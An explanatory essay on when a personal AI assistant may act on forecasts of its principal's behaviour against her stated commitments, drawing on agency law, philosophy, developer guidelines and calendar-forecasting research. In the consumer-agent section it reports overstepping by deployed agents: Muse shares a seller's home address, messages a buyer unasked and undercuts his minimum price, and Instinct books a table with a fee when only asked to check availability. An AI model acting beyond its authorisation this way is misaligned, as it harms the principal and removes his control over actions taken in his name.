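# When an assistant should act on predicted intentions rather than stated commitments

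## The choice an assistant faces

A personal AI assistant is a program that manages part of someone's affairs, typically a calendar, a mailbox or some shopping accounts, and can make changes there as well as report on them. To work out what the person wants, it can use what they have said in instructions, standing rules and promises to other people. It can also predict what they will do or would like done, based on their past behaviour and whatever else it can read. The stated wishes and the prediction usually agree. When they don't, someone, usually the designer well in advance, has to decide which one the assistant follows and whether it checks with the person first.

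Better forecasting does not remove that choice. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of systems that act before anyone asks, distinguishes predictive systems from proactive ones. Predictive systems estimate a future state or need, while proactive systems also decide whether and how to act on the estimate. Lee argues that the main research problem is now deciding when to act, rather than raising accuracy.

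Suppose it is Wednesday morning, and Dana has accepted an invitation to a review meeting on Thursday at 3 pm. She has told the four colleagues who will be there that she is coming, but she missed eight of the last ten meetings of this kind that she accepted. Her assistant can see her calendar and mail.

The assistant can do nothing. If Dana then acts as her record suggests, four people will wait for her and she won't come, but whether to keep her commitment remains her decision. It can ask her, which interrupts her and may irritate her, since she has already answered the invitation once. It can prepare something she is free to discard, such as an unsent note of apology or a private hold on a Friday slot, and leave it where she will see it. Or it can withdraw her acceptance. A withdrawal is much harder to undo than a draft because, although Dana can accept the invitation again with one click,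 her colleagues may already have moved the meeting or dropped her item from the agenda.

### Terms

Dana is the principal, the person the assistant acts for. Her acceptance is a stated commitment, meaning something the principal has said to settle a matter. A stated commitment can be an instruction, a standing rule, a plan or a promise to someone else. Her acceptance conflicts with a predicted intention, which is the assistant's estimate of what she will do or want, based on evidence other than a direct statement on the point.

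An assistant needs separate estimates of what its principal will do and what they will want. A behaviour forecast is the probability that the principal will do something if the assistant doesn't intervene. A wish forecast is the probability that the principal, if asked now and informed, would want the assistant to take a given action. Since Dana missed eight of ten meetings, the assistant might put the behaviour forecast for her skipping the review at about 0.8. The wish forecast for withdrawing her acceptance depends on why she missed them. She may have been held up each time by a 2 pm call that ran over, and been annoyed with herself. She would then want a reminder or help ending the call, and the wish forecast for withdrawal might be 0.1. If she instead accepts every invitation out of politeness and would be glad to have someone decline for her, it might be 0.7. The attendance record is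 consistent with both explanations. A wish forecast is also specific to one action, so on the same morning it could be 0.1 for withdrawing her acceptance and 0.9 for sending a reminder.

An assistant can use two thresholds to turn a wish forecast into a decision. Above the ask threshold, asking is better than doing nothing, and above the act threshold, acting without asking is better than asking. Suppose the thresholds for withdrawing an acceptance are 0.2 and 0.95 (invented figures, like the others here). The assistant would then ask the Dana who accepts out of politeness about withdrawing, but not the Dana whose calls run over. This method relies on calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a probability of 0.7, for example, happen about 70% of the time. If they happen only 40% of the time, even well-chosen thresholds will give bad decisions.

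A principal can also give standing permission, a single approval for a described class of later actions, such as declining anything that clashes with the school run. Overreach is an action outside what the principal authorised, whether or not it causes further harm. An unauthorised withdrawal is therefore overreach even if Dana was going to skip the review and nobody minded. The opposite fault is over-asking, which means asking for confirmation when the principal would rather the assistant had acted or kept quiet.

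### How a forecast can stand to a statement

Dana's review is one of four situations in which an assistant might act on a forecast. An argument that works for one of them often fails for another.

- The forecast fills a gap in an instruction. Dana says "book the usual room", and the assistant works out which room that is.
- The forecast anticipates a need nobody has stated. The assistant gets out last quarter's figures because Dana went looking for them before each of the past three reviews.
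- The forecast contradicts a commitment. Dana has promised to attend on Thursday, and her record suggests that she will not.
- The forecast contradicts a rule the principal made to restrain herself. Dana has told the assistant to keep Friday mornings free for writing however tempted she is, and an invitation arrives that she would almost certainly accept.

When the assistant picks the usual room, it uses a prediction to carry out the instruction, which it could not do without some guess. When it fetches the figures, it overrides nothing Dana said, so the only doubt is whether she welcomes the help. The Thursday review is harder because the prediction conflicts with something she said, and four other people have planned around her statement.

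The Friday rule is also odd because more accurate predictions help least there. Dana made the rule because she expected to be tempted, so a confident forecast that she will give in adds nothing to what she already knew. Raising that forecast from 60% to 99% gives the assistant no more reason to break the rule. Evidence that she has changed her mind about the rule itself would be a reason, but that is a separate question from whether she will give in.

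### From DWIM to interface agents

Programs that act on guessed intentions are older than the personal computer. According to Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983), Warren Teitelman added a facility called DWIM, for "do what I mean", to a version of the programming language Lisp in 1968, and it carried over into that version's successor, Interlisp. When a program hit certain errors, such as the name of a function that did not exist, DWIM tried to work out what the programmer had meant. In an example from the chapter on *DWIM* in the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, a programmer types PRETTYPRNT. DWIM searches a list of functions the user often calls, finds PRETTYPRINT, reports the substitution and carries on.

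The programmer chose how much freedom to give DWIM. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, DWIM announced a correction and waited for approval. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections without asking but still reported them. In both modes, DWIM corrected without asking any misspelling in a line just typed for immediate execution, but it needed approval to replace a 9 with a left parenthesis (the two shared a key) inside a stored program. Even in CAUTIOUS mode, a correction could go through without an answer. If the programmer did not respond within a set number of seconds, DWIM used the default answer, which was initially yes for spelling corrections. A programmer who wanted more time could press the space bar to make DWIM wait indefinitely.

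The manual defends this on the grounds that a wrong correction does no harm. The program had already stopped, so the programmer would have had to step in anyway. The programmer can interrupt, undo the change and make the repair by hand. The only exception it gives is a mistaken correction that starts a destructive computation before anyone can interrupt, which had never happened when the manual was written.

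The argument works for spelling errors. Nobody types PRETTYPRNT on purpose, so DWIM was nearly always filling a gap rather than contradicting the user. Neither half of the argument applies to Dana's review. Nothing has broken on Wednesday morning, and if the assistant does nothing, her acceptance stands and may well turn out to be true. And no UNDO command can take back a message that four colleagues have read.

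By the 1990s, work on programs that guess a user's intentions had moved from typing errors to mail, news and diaries. Researchers disagreed about whether programs should guess at all. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab built interface agents, programs that watch a user's habits and take over some of the work. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland favoured direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects, sees the result at once and can reverse it. They debated in public in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* published the exchange that year as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*.

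Shneiderman argued that people want to predict what their software will do and that a program that adapts to its own guesses about them makes this harder. When it guesses wrong, it is also unclear who is responsible. Maes replied that people had more to keep track of than they could manage by hand, and that much of it changed while they were not looking, so they would have to delegate some of it. Maes did not want agents to replace direct manipulation, and had already given users some control over when agents acted. *Agents That Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994) describes agents, including a meeting scheduler, with two confidence levels that the user could set. If the agent's confidence was above the "tell-me" level, it offered a suggestion, and if it was above the higher "do-it" level, it went ahead.

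Maes was right that people would delegate. Shneiderman's question about who is responsible for a wrong guess is still open, and it matters most when the guess contradicts a promise. Later researchers mostly looked for ways to share the initiative between user and program, which Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, called mixed-initiative computing. They often tested this on calendars, as with Horvitz's LookOut at Microsoft and Electric Elves at the University of Southern California.

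### What consumer agents do unasked

In late 2026 the public can get agents much like those Maes described. Meta launched one called Muse in early September, OpenAI followed at the end of that month with agents it calls dots, and Google offers Gemini Spark. Meta and OpenAI both describe their agents as proactive. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* that people apply that word to plain reminders as readily as to systems that act on a user's goals.

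Without a request, these agents mostly read and make suggestions. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two delivery options with prices. After the user picks one, the dot waits for approval before placing the order. When dots start background research on their own, OpenAI limits them to tools that can read but not change anything. Muse also makes unprompted suggestions, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can act on details a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions when it is about to send dinner invitations.

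Even reading a user's data has caused a dispute. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) recounts a report by the columnist Jason Aten that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, though he had not given it that access. A Meta spokesperson replied that the feature is entirely opt-in and requires users to turn on two separate settings.

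By default, assistants usually ask before making changes that matter to other people. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists replying to invitations, moving meetings and cancelling events among the things Spark can do. It also lists sending communications and modifying the user's data among the actions for which Google designed Spark to seek confirmation. Withdrawing Dana's acceptance would involve both, so Spark should ask her first.

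Meta promises that Muse will check before "sensitive actions", such as emails and purchases, and a separate program called Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them, partly because Meta's executives worry that people who face constant requests will approve them by reflex. Declining an invitation could count as either sensitive or lower-risk, so it is harder to tell whether Muse would ask first. Starting cautiously seems to fit what users want, since Zargham and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred an agent to take little initiative at first and more as they got used to it.

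An assistant asks for confirmation less often when the user has given it standing permission. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* includes a prompt for a traveller who wants the agent to find local events in Bali and add them to the calendar on free days. The traveller has approved this kind of action, but the agent must predict which events the traveller would choose. Spark can also run a task whenever a certain kind of message arrives, and Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the example of an email from the user's manager that contains something to do. Google warns on its main help page that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. Spark can also make bulk changes to a user's private to-do list without confirmation.

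Grantham-Philips reported a case in which such a permission allowed more than the user expected. In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying he was there. Robb didn't know about any of this. He later traced the disclosure of his address to an "always allow" permission he had granted when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile. He had assumed that, whatever the setting, Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address.

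On another item, Muse apparently told a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Offering a price below the minimum contradicts an explicit instruction. When Muse gave out the address, it followed the wording of a permission Robb had granted but did something he had never meant to allow.

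## Deciding what a stated commitment settles

Robb had told Muse two things about selling on Marketplace. His "always allow" setting permitted a range of actions without requiring any of them, and his minimum price ruled out every offer below it. An assistant that stores both as preferences and weighs them against a forecast in the same way will make mistakes that better forecasting can't fix. It should first work out what each statement was for.

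Wording alone often doesn't show what kind of statement someone is making. Suppose Dana says, "I'll be at the review on Thursday." If she is replying to the organiser, she is making a promise. If she is telling her assistant how to plan the afternoon, she is giving an instruction to keep the hour free. If she says it to herself after missing two reviews in a row, she is making a resolution. If a friend has asked where to find her at three, she may only be guessing where she will be.

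| Kind of statement | Example from Dana | What it rules out | Who can lift it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction about herself | "I'll probably still be on a call at three." | Nothing | Nobody needs to |
| Instruction | "Keep Thursday at three free." | Booking anything else in that hour | Dana |
| Resolution | "I'm going to start turning up to these." | Treating her attendance as an open question | Dana, by thinking again |
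| Promise to others | "I'll be there," to four colleagues | Treating her own change of mind as a release | The colleagues |
| Prohibition | "Never cancel on anyone without asking me." | A class of actions, however useful one of them looks | Dana |

A user's prediction about her own actions is not a commitment, because it settles nothing. If Dana expects to be on a call at three and the assistant sees that the other party has cancelled, it should go by the cancellation. One way to tell predictions from commitments, which goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, is to ask what has gone wrong if the words turn out false. If Dana's prediction fails, she was mistaken, but if she breaks a promise, the fault lies in what she did. An assistant that treats her promise only as evidence of where she will be misses this difference.

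Resolutions and promises also end differently. If Dana decides on Wednesday night that she no longer cares about turning up to reviews, her resolution ends, but she is still bound by her promise to four people. She may decide to break it or ask them to release her, and the assistant can help with either. But even a perfect prediction that she wants to get out of the meeting would not show that she is no longer bound by the promise.

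A sensible assistant uses an instruction's purpose to fill in details, but it can also stretch that purpose too far. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, recounts a case that *Forbes* had reported. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. Yeh presumably wanted dinner, but he had only asked what was open, so the choice of table was still his.

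### Plans as settled questions

If the assistant has a good forecast of what Dana will do, it isn't obvious why her acceptance should carry further weight. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, has given the best-known answer. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he argues against philosophers who reduce an intention to a combination of desires and beliefs. He thinks they leave out the fact that people are planning creatures, who often settle in advance what they will do. On the reductive view, Dana's intention to attend is something like wanting to attend and expecting that she will, so an assistant with good estimates of both would know all there was to know about her intention.

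*The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2016) describes an earlier plan as a framework for later thinking: it raises the question of how to carry the plan out and rules out options that conflict with it. Once Dana has decided to attend, she has to get the figures and finish her 2 pm call on time. She no longer considers a dentist's offer of a 3 pm appointment, even if she would have preferred it had both invitations arrived together. In Bratman's account, people can change their plans but don't readily reconsider them. People have limited time to deliberate, and neither Dana nor her colleagues could plan around a decision that she made afresh every hour.

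On this account, an assistant should help Dana carry out her commitment, turn down whatever conflicts with it, and not reopen the question of whether she will attend unless something relevant has changed since she decided. If the organiser moves the review to 5 pm or drops her item from the agenda, the assistant has a reason to raise the matter again. Her attendance record is a weaker reason because she already knows her own history. But people don't usually count their absences, so she may not realise that she has missed eight of the last ten meetings. In that case the assistant can tell her the number and leave the decision to her.

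One difficulty in applying Bratman to calendars is that an acceptance may have no plan behind it. Someone who clicks "accept" to clear a notification hasn't settled anything in Bratman's sense. If Dana accepts everything that way, her click is poor evidence of an intention, and the assistant would be wrong to treat her afternoon as carefully planned. Her promise still stands, though, because her colleagues saw an acceptance and had no way of knowing how little thought went into it.

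### What agency law would allow

Courts had to decide what one person may do in another's name long before assistant software existed. The usual American summary of their answers is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. Section 1.01, as printed in the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees that the other shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. A program is not a person and can't consent in the ordinary sense, so this report uses these rules as a model of good conduct rather than as law that binds an assistant. Vogel, a former associate deputy attorney general, writes that nobody has yet settled what authorisation means when software acts.

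Two sections matter for Dana. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the act, and bases that belief on the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has said or done to make those wishes known. *Actual Authority*, a teaching text from Open Casebook, separates whether the belief is reasonable from whether it rests on the principal's manifestations. A shrewd guess about someone's wishes, drawn from other people's habits, might be reasonable but would still confer no authority, because it doesn't rest on the principal's manifestations.

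Under Section 2.02, the authority covers what the principal has designated or implied, along with acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Another chapter on Open Casebook applies this to a person asked to repair some brakes. That person can clearly turn a socket anticlockwise without separate permission, but not open a laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering parts is less clear-cut, but is probably allowed if the repair can't go ahead without them. Instinct's booking fails the same test, because nobody has to book a table to find out which tables are free.

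Suppose first that Dana has asked the assistant to look after her diary and has accepted the invitation to the review, but has said nothing more about it. The assistant may remind her, fetch the figures and keep the hour clear, since all of that is incidental to a meeting she has agreed to attend. If she accepts invitations out of politeness, it may even be reasonable to believe that she would welcome the assistant withdrawing her acceptance. But that belief rests on her absences on eight afternoons, and she did not communicate a wish to the assistant by being absent. Withdrawing her acceptance fails the second check because the only thing she has made known about this meeting is that she is coming.

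One earlier exchange could change that result. Say the assistant asked her in the spring about withdrawing from a meeting, and she answered, "Yes, and do that whenever you can see I won't make it." She has then given standing permission to act on a forecast of her behaviour. The assistant still has to judge whether that permission covers Thursday, because she may have meant days when she was stuck on a train rather than a general habit of not turning up.

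Suppose instead that the assistant asks Dana on Wednesday morning whether to keep the review, and she replies, "Keep it." The assistant now has no authority to withdraw, however likely it thinks she is to miss the review. Her reply also strengthens the case for helping her get there, for instance by warning her at 2.45 that her call has to end. Her words may need interpreting, and under section 2.02 an agent should give them the meaning it knows the principal attaches to them or, if it doesn't know, the meaning a reasonable person in its position would find. If Dana usually says "keep it" when she wants an entry left on her calendar for information, the assistant should not treat the reply as a new commitment to attend.

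Dana can still reverse her instruction to "keep it." An agent's authority depends on what it reasonably believes when it acts, and a principal can send new instructions at any time. If Dana writes at 1 pm on Thursday, "I can't do this one, get me out of it," the assistant may withdraw her acceptance. Predicting at noon that she will send that message does not give the assistant the same authority.

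Human assistants make judgements of this sort all day, but Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008) remarked that secretaries' work had received almost no attention as a form of assistance. They studied assistants together with the people they supported, and built a model of the work and the skills it takes. For *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators*, Dabbish and Baker (2003) interviewed administrative assistants publicly recognised for their ability, and turned the answers into if-then rules for when to let an interruption through. An assistant who decides that a caller can wait is acting on a prediction of what the manager wants, often without any instruction about that caller, but the manager has delegated the screening of interruptions. Sending apologies for a meeting the manager has accepted reverses the manager's own decision, and skill at screening callers is not evidence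 of permission to do that.

### Whether forecasting someone against their word wrongs them

Agency law limits what an assistant does with a forecast, but a more demanding view holds that there is something wrong with even making one once a person has given her word. This view draws on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which contrasts two attitudes towards people. In the participant attitude, we resent, thank and forgive people, and we hold them answerable for what they tell us. In the objective attitude, we see a person as something to manage, treat or work around. On this view, someone who hears Dana say "I'll be there" and then looks up her attendance record has taken the objective attitude towards her.

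The philosopher Berislav Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, makes this idea more precise by starting from a puzzle about the person who promises. People often promise things that they have good evidence they may not do. If they don't believe they will follow through, they seem insincere, and if they do believe it, they seem irrational. Marušić argues that they need not be either. When it is up to us whether we do something, our practical reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. Dana can answer "Will I go on Thursday?" by deciding whether to go, rather than by counting the Thursdays she has missed. The puzzle applies to many everyday promises. The examples in Brinkerhoff (2021), *The Promising Puzzle*, are promises to stay faithful, to be on time and to quit smoking. A ban on promising against the odds would rule out many of the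 promises people care about most.

In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) argue that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise only to try. Marušić rejects this in the 3:AM interview *Evidence, agency and bad faith*, and defends committing fully to difficult things, above all to resisting temptation. The dispute makes a small practical difference for Dana. If D'Cruz and Kalef are right, she should answer the next invitation with "I'll try to make it", and an assistant that knows her record could usefully suggest those words. If Marušić is right, that suggestion invites her to offer her colleagues less than she honestly could.

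Even if Marušić is right about Dana, it doesn't follow that her assistant should share her confidence. Her reasons for going can bear on what she believes because attending is up to her, and it isn't up to the assistant. Getting from "Dana may believe she will come" to "her assistant ought to believe it too" requires a further premise, that respecting her means taking her at her word. That premise has force between friends, but less between a person and a program, which can't feel let down by her and isn't her friend. Strawson himself allowed that people can sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for reasons of policy among others.

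There is also a positive case for forecasting. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect people have responsibilities of self-management, which seem to require them to allow for the predictable ways they go wrong. One example is a phone call on Mother's Day. Calling would be nice, but only if you will be kind, and you know from past calls that you will probably say something cruel. Calling anyway because being kind is up to you seems irresponsible. White grants some truth to the objection that self-prediction can become a way to evade responsibility. But if Dana may plan around her own weaknesses, it is hard to see why someone helping her shouldn't do the same.

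How the assistant uses the forecast matters. If it warns her at 2.45 that her call must end, it treats her failure as a real possibility and makes it less likely, and she still decides whether to go. If it tells four colleagues on Wednesday not to expect her, it has broken her word for her. Strawson's complaint has force in the second case because the assistant has stopped treating the decision as hers.

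### Rules made against a later self

Dana's rule about Friday mornings resembles Odysseus's orders to his crew. He wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, so he had the crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. If they had followed his latest wish instead, they would have defeated the purpose of the orders.

Such rules cause trouble for the wish forecast because it predicts only what the person wants at that moment. At 8.30 on a Friday, with a tempting invitation on the screen, the estimated probability that Dana would want to accept might be 0.9. The assistant should instead estimate whether she would want an exception if asked on a quiet Tuesday. She might want one for a colleague's leaving breakfast, but probably not for a routine catch-up.

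An express instruction on Friday to accept, unlike a prediction that she will give one, would displace the rule, because agency law goes by the principal's wishes at the time the agent acts. That seems right for a competent adult deciding how to use her own mornings. She can protect herself further by saying in advance that changes to the rule take effect only after 24 hours. An assistant that then holds the invitation overnight is following her instructions. If she insists on overriding the delay too, the assistant can remind her why she set it, but refusing outright would be acting as her guardian.

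A rule can also stay in force after the reason for it has gone. Suppose Dana finished her book in June, and by October the assistant has declined nine invitations to protect hours she now spends on email. When she made the rule, she would not have wanted it enforced in this situation. Frequent breaches don't show that a rule is obsolete, because people will be tempted to break any rule they made to resist temptation. It is better evidence if the rule's purpose has gone, or if Dana books over her Fridays days ahead with nobody pressing her. Even then, the assistant should ask her whether to keep the rule rather than quietly stop enforcing it. If she sets a review date when she makes the rule, the assistant can raise the question then without predicting what she wants.

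### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match that vision.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand intentions and values as well as specific instructions, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage very close to Dana's case, in which OpenAI warns equally against a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may consider how a user would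 respond to relevant information or more time to think, and may point out, for example, that the user could regret an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made.

That rules out withdrawing Dana's acceptance because of a forecast alone. According to Mowshowitz, under the new text the model should also check when it expects that a person might not endorse a request on reflection, and should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. So if Dana has forbidden cancellations, the assistant may not ask the organiser to drop her from the invitation instead. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about hard cases. Dana's case is hard if she accepts out of politeness. Under OpenAI's guidance, the assistant should probably check with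 her, but a person who accepts forty invitations a month may not want to be asked about each one.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, should guide the company's AI models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. By that standard, an assistant may interpret an instruction generously only if doing so breaks no rule. It would not book a meeting on Dana's Friday mornings, even if that meant failing to schedule one she had asked for, and it would have to tell her that it had failed.

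A related proposal concerns much more capable systems. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) suggests that the central goal of the first AGIs, meaning AI systems with general human-level abilities, should be to follow instructions. In a version Herd calls "do what I mean and check", the system works out what a person meant by what they said, and the person can correct it in conversation. Developers then don't have to specify human values precisely in advance, and they can treat the system as a collaborator in keeping it aligned. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd judges this kind of alignment less easy than before but more likely to be what developers attempt.

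Like DWIM, Herd's formula works best when a person's words don't fully convey what they mean. Dana's meaning was clear when she accepted the review, so an assistant following the formula would get her to the meeting and check with her before doing anything else about it.

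## Forecasting what the principal will do

An assistant trying to get Dana to her meeting still needs to forecast whether she will attend, because it should warn her at 2.45 only if she is likely to miss it. So far the forecast has been simply that she misses eight meetings in ten. Researchers have worked on better forecasts since the early 1990s, using records of people's habits, their computer activity and, more recently, language models.

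### Learning from similar cases

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes an agent that predicts how its user will respond to a meeting invitation. The agent starts with very little knowledge of the user. Each time the user handles an invitation, it stores the situation and the user's action. When a new invitation arrives, it finds the most similar stored situations and predicts the same action. A situation consists of 32 features of the meeting, any meetings that clash with it, and the user's schedule that day and week.

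To compare two situations, the agent measures how far apart they are on each feature and takes a weighted sum of those distances. It learns both the distances and the weights from the user's record. Two values of a feature are close if the user has tended to act the same way for both. If Dana treats invitations from her manager and from her manager's manager alike, those two organisers are close together. A feature gets a large weight if its present value has been a good predictor of what she did. If she declines almost everything before 9 am, start time gets a large weight for an 8.30 meeting but may get very little for one at 2 pm.

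The agent then takes the five nearest situations. It scores each action by adding 1/distance for the cases in which the user took that action, so closer cases count for more. Suppose Dana's assistant works this way. She accepted in four of the five nearest cases, at distances 2, 4, 5 and 8, and declined in the fifth, at distance 4. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 1.075 and declining scores 0.25, so the agent predicts that she will accept.

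It also calculates how confident it is:

confidence = (1 − (a/p) ÷ (b/q)) × (p + q)/5

Here *a* is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and *p* is the number of such cases among the five. *b* and *q* are the same measures for cases with any other action. Only cases within a maximum distance, which Kozierok and Maes set at 12, count towards *p* and *q*. The agent treats a negative result as zero.

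In Dana's case, a/p is 2/4, or 0.5, and b/q is 4/1, or 4, so her assistant's confidence is (1 − 0.5/4) × 5/5 = 0.875. If the acceptance at distance 8 had been at distance 14, it would be too remote to count, *p* would fall to 3, and the confidence would drop to about 0.67. The formula lowers the confidence when the five cases had different outcomes and also when few of them closely resemble the new invitation.

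When the agent predicts wrongly, it shows the user the past cases that led to the prediction. The user can reply that the agent overrated or underrated something, such as the organiser's importance, and the agent then adjusts that rating slightly.

Kozierok and Maes tested the agent on an invented research group of a professor, her director and six students, mostly modelled on real colleagues. They gave each person a timetable and preferences about when to meet, then wrote several months of invitations and each person's responses. The first five predictions for each person were more or less random. *Learning Interface Agents* reports that all seven agents tested eventually made mostly correct predictions. The agents had high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones.

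This test is easy because invented people with fixed characteristics behave consistently. Maes and Kozierok expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the learning, and had only just begun trying the calendar agent on people in their own office. They also thought the approach would work only where behaviour is repetitive and differs from person to person, which seems true of answering invitations.

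A bigger problem in Dana's case is that the agent predicts how people answer invitations. It would have correctly predicted that she would accept the review, but a record of her answers can't show whether she turned up.

### Predicting who turns up

*Augmenting Shared Personal Calendars* (Tullio, Goecks and colleagues, 2002) studied the calendars of a seven-person university group for two months. The members attended only 52% of 381 entries. Many of the absences were probably not broken promises, since people also use calendars as memory aids and leave routine meetings on them when something else has come up. In 12% of the absences, the person attended a conflicting event instead. Dana misses more than most, but a calendar entry is not strong evidence that its owner will attend.

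The group was using Augur, a shared calendar that forecasts attendance with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how variables influence one another, together with the probabilities that link them. Tullio and Elizabeth Mynatt had built the network by hand from interviews with students and faculty. The chance that someone attends an event depends on its priority, the priority of any event that clashes with it, and whether the person is available. Priority depends on factors such as the type of event, whether it recurs, the person's role in it and whether they have set a reminder. Each user has a separate copy of the network, which can learn from a daily attendance checklist if the user fills one in.

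Augur often had to infer the facts it needed for its forecasts. The handheld organisers that supplied its data had no field for an event's type or location, so the software worked out both from the wording of the entry. It got the type right 80% of the time and the location 82%. It also couldn't track where people were during the day, so it relied on what they had said in interviews.

Augur showed colleagues its attendance forecasts so that they could work out where to find each other for a quick word. Next to each event, it displayed an icon for every colleague who had also scheduled it. The icon was fainter if the colleague was less likely to attend, and the box around it was coloured on a five-step scale from bright green to bright red.

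Some members of the group responded to calendar sharing by making entries private or rewording them, for example by changing "Dr. Monroe" to "Monroe". In a later four-month deployment at a university, most participants resisted adopting the system, partly because its predictions were uncertain and partly because of concerns about privacy and how it made them look. Tullio argues in *Exploring the Design and Use of Forecasting Groupware Applications* (2005) that forecast quality affects both users' privacy and how a shared calendar represents them to others.

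If Dana's assistant predicts that she won't attend and puts a red box beside her name, the organiser will take it to mean she isn't coming. That comes close to withdrawing her acceptance, and the forecast might be wrong. The assistant should show such a forecast only to Dana unless she has agreed to share it.

In *Coordinate*, Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2002) at Microsoft had software learn the structure of the network from data. They took 659 appointments from six months of one user's calendar and asked the user to mark which ones they had attended. The software learned from the first 559 appointments and predicted attendance at the last 100 with 92% accuracy. The user had attended 64% of all the appointments, so a program that always predicted attendance would have been right about 64% of the time over the whole set.

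Coordinate's most useful clues included the user's reply to the invitation, the meeting's length, whether it recurred, the number of people invited, and whether the invitation came from an individual or through a mailing list. Coordinate therefore treated an acceptance as one piece of evidence among several, which is sensible when the only goal is to predict where someone will be.

The 92% figure is encouraging but comes from a single person. With only 100 test appointments, the true accuracy for that person could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 96%. *Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) reports the same accuracy for a system that uses attendance forecasts to handle phone calls. It also reports the same numbers of training and test appointments, so this looks like the same experiment.

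An attendance forecast also depends on a correct record of past attendance. To save users work, Coordinate drafted that record and let them correct it. If someone used their desktop computer through much of a meeting, the draft marked them absent. That rule made sense when meetings took place in a room away from people's desks, but people now type during video calls. If Dana's assistant still used the 2002 rule, some of her eight absences might be meetings she joined from her desk. The assistant should show her the list of absences before it relies on the number.

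### What her word adds to her record

Psychologists have spent about 50 years measuring how well people's intentions predict what they do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines several large reviews covering 465 studies and finds a correlation of 0.42.

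Suppose half the people in a group intend to do something and half end up doing it. If intentions and behaviour were uncorrelated, 50% would act as they had said they would. A correlation of 0.42 raises that to 71%, and 0.53 raises it to about 77%. What people say they will do therefore helps predict what they do, but roughly a quarter would still act differently.

A correlation between intention and behaviour can't show whether the intention caused the behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) addresses this with 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. According to McDermott (2016), intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

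Most of the gap comes from people who mean to act and don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Much less of it comes from people who do what they had no intention of doing. This suggests that an assistant should be slower to doubt a refusal than an acceptance. If Dana had declined the review, the assistant would need strong evidence to predict that she would turn up anyway.

People fail to do what they intend for many reasons, including simple forgetting. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier. When their attention was divided, 24% forgot. People also miss the chance to act, skip necessary preparation or find something more tempting to do. In one study of psychotherapy patients, those who worried about an upcoming appointment were more likely to miss it, even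 though they strongly intended to go. Dana's 2 pm call could make her forget the review or leave her no time for it.

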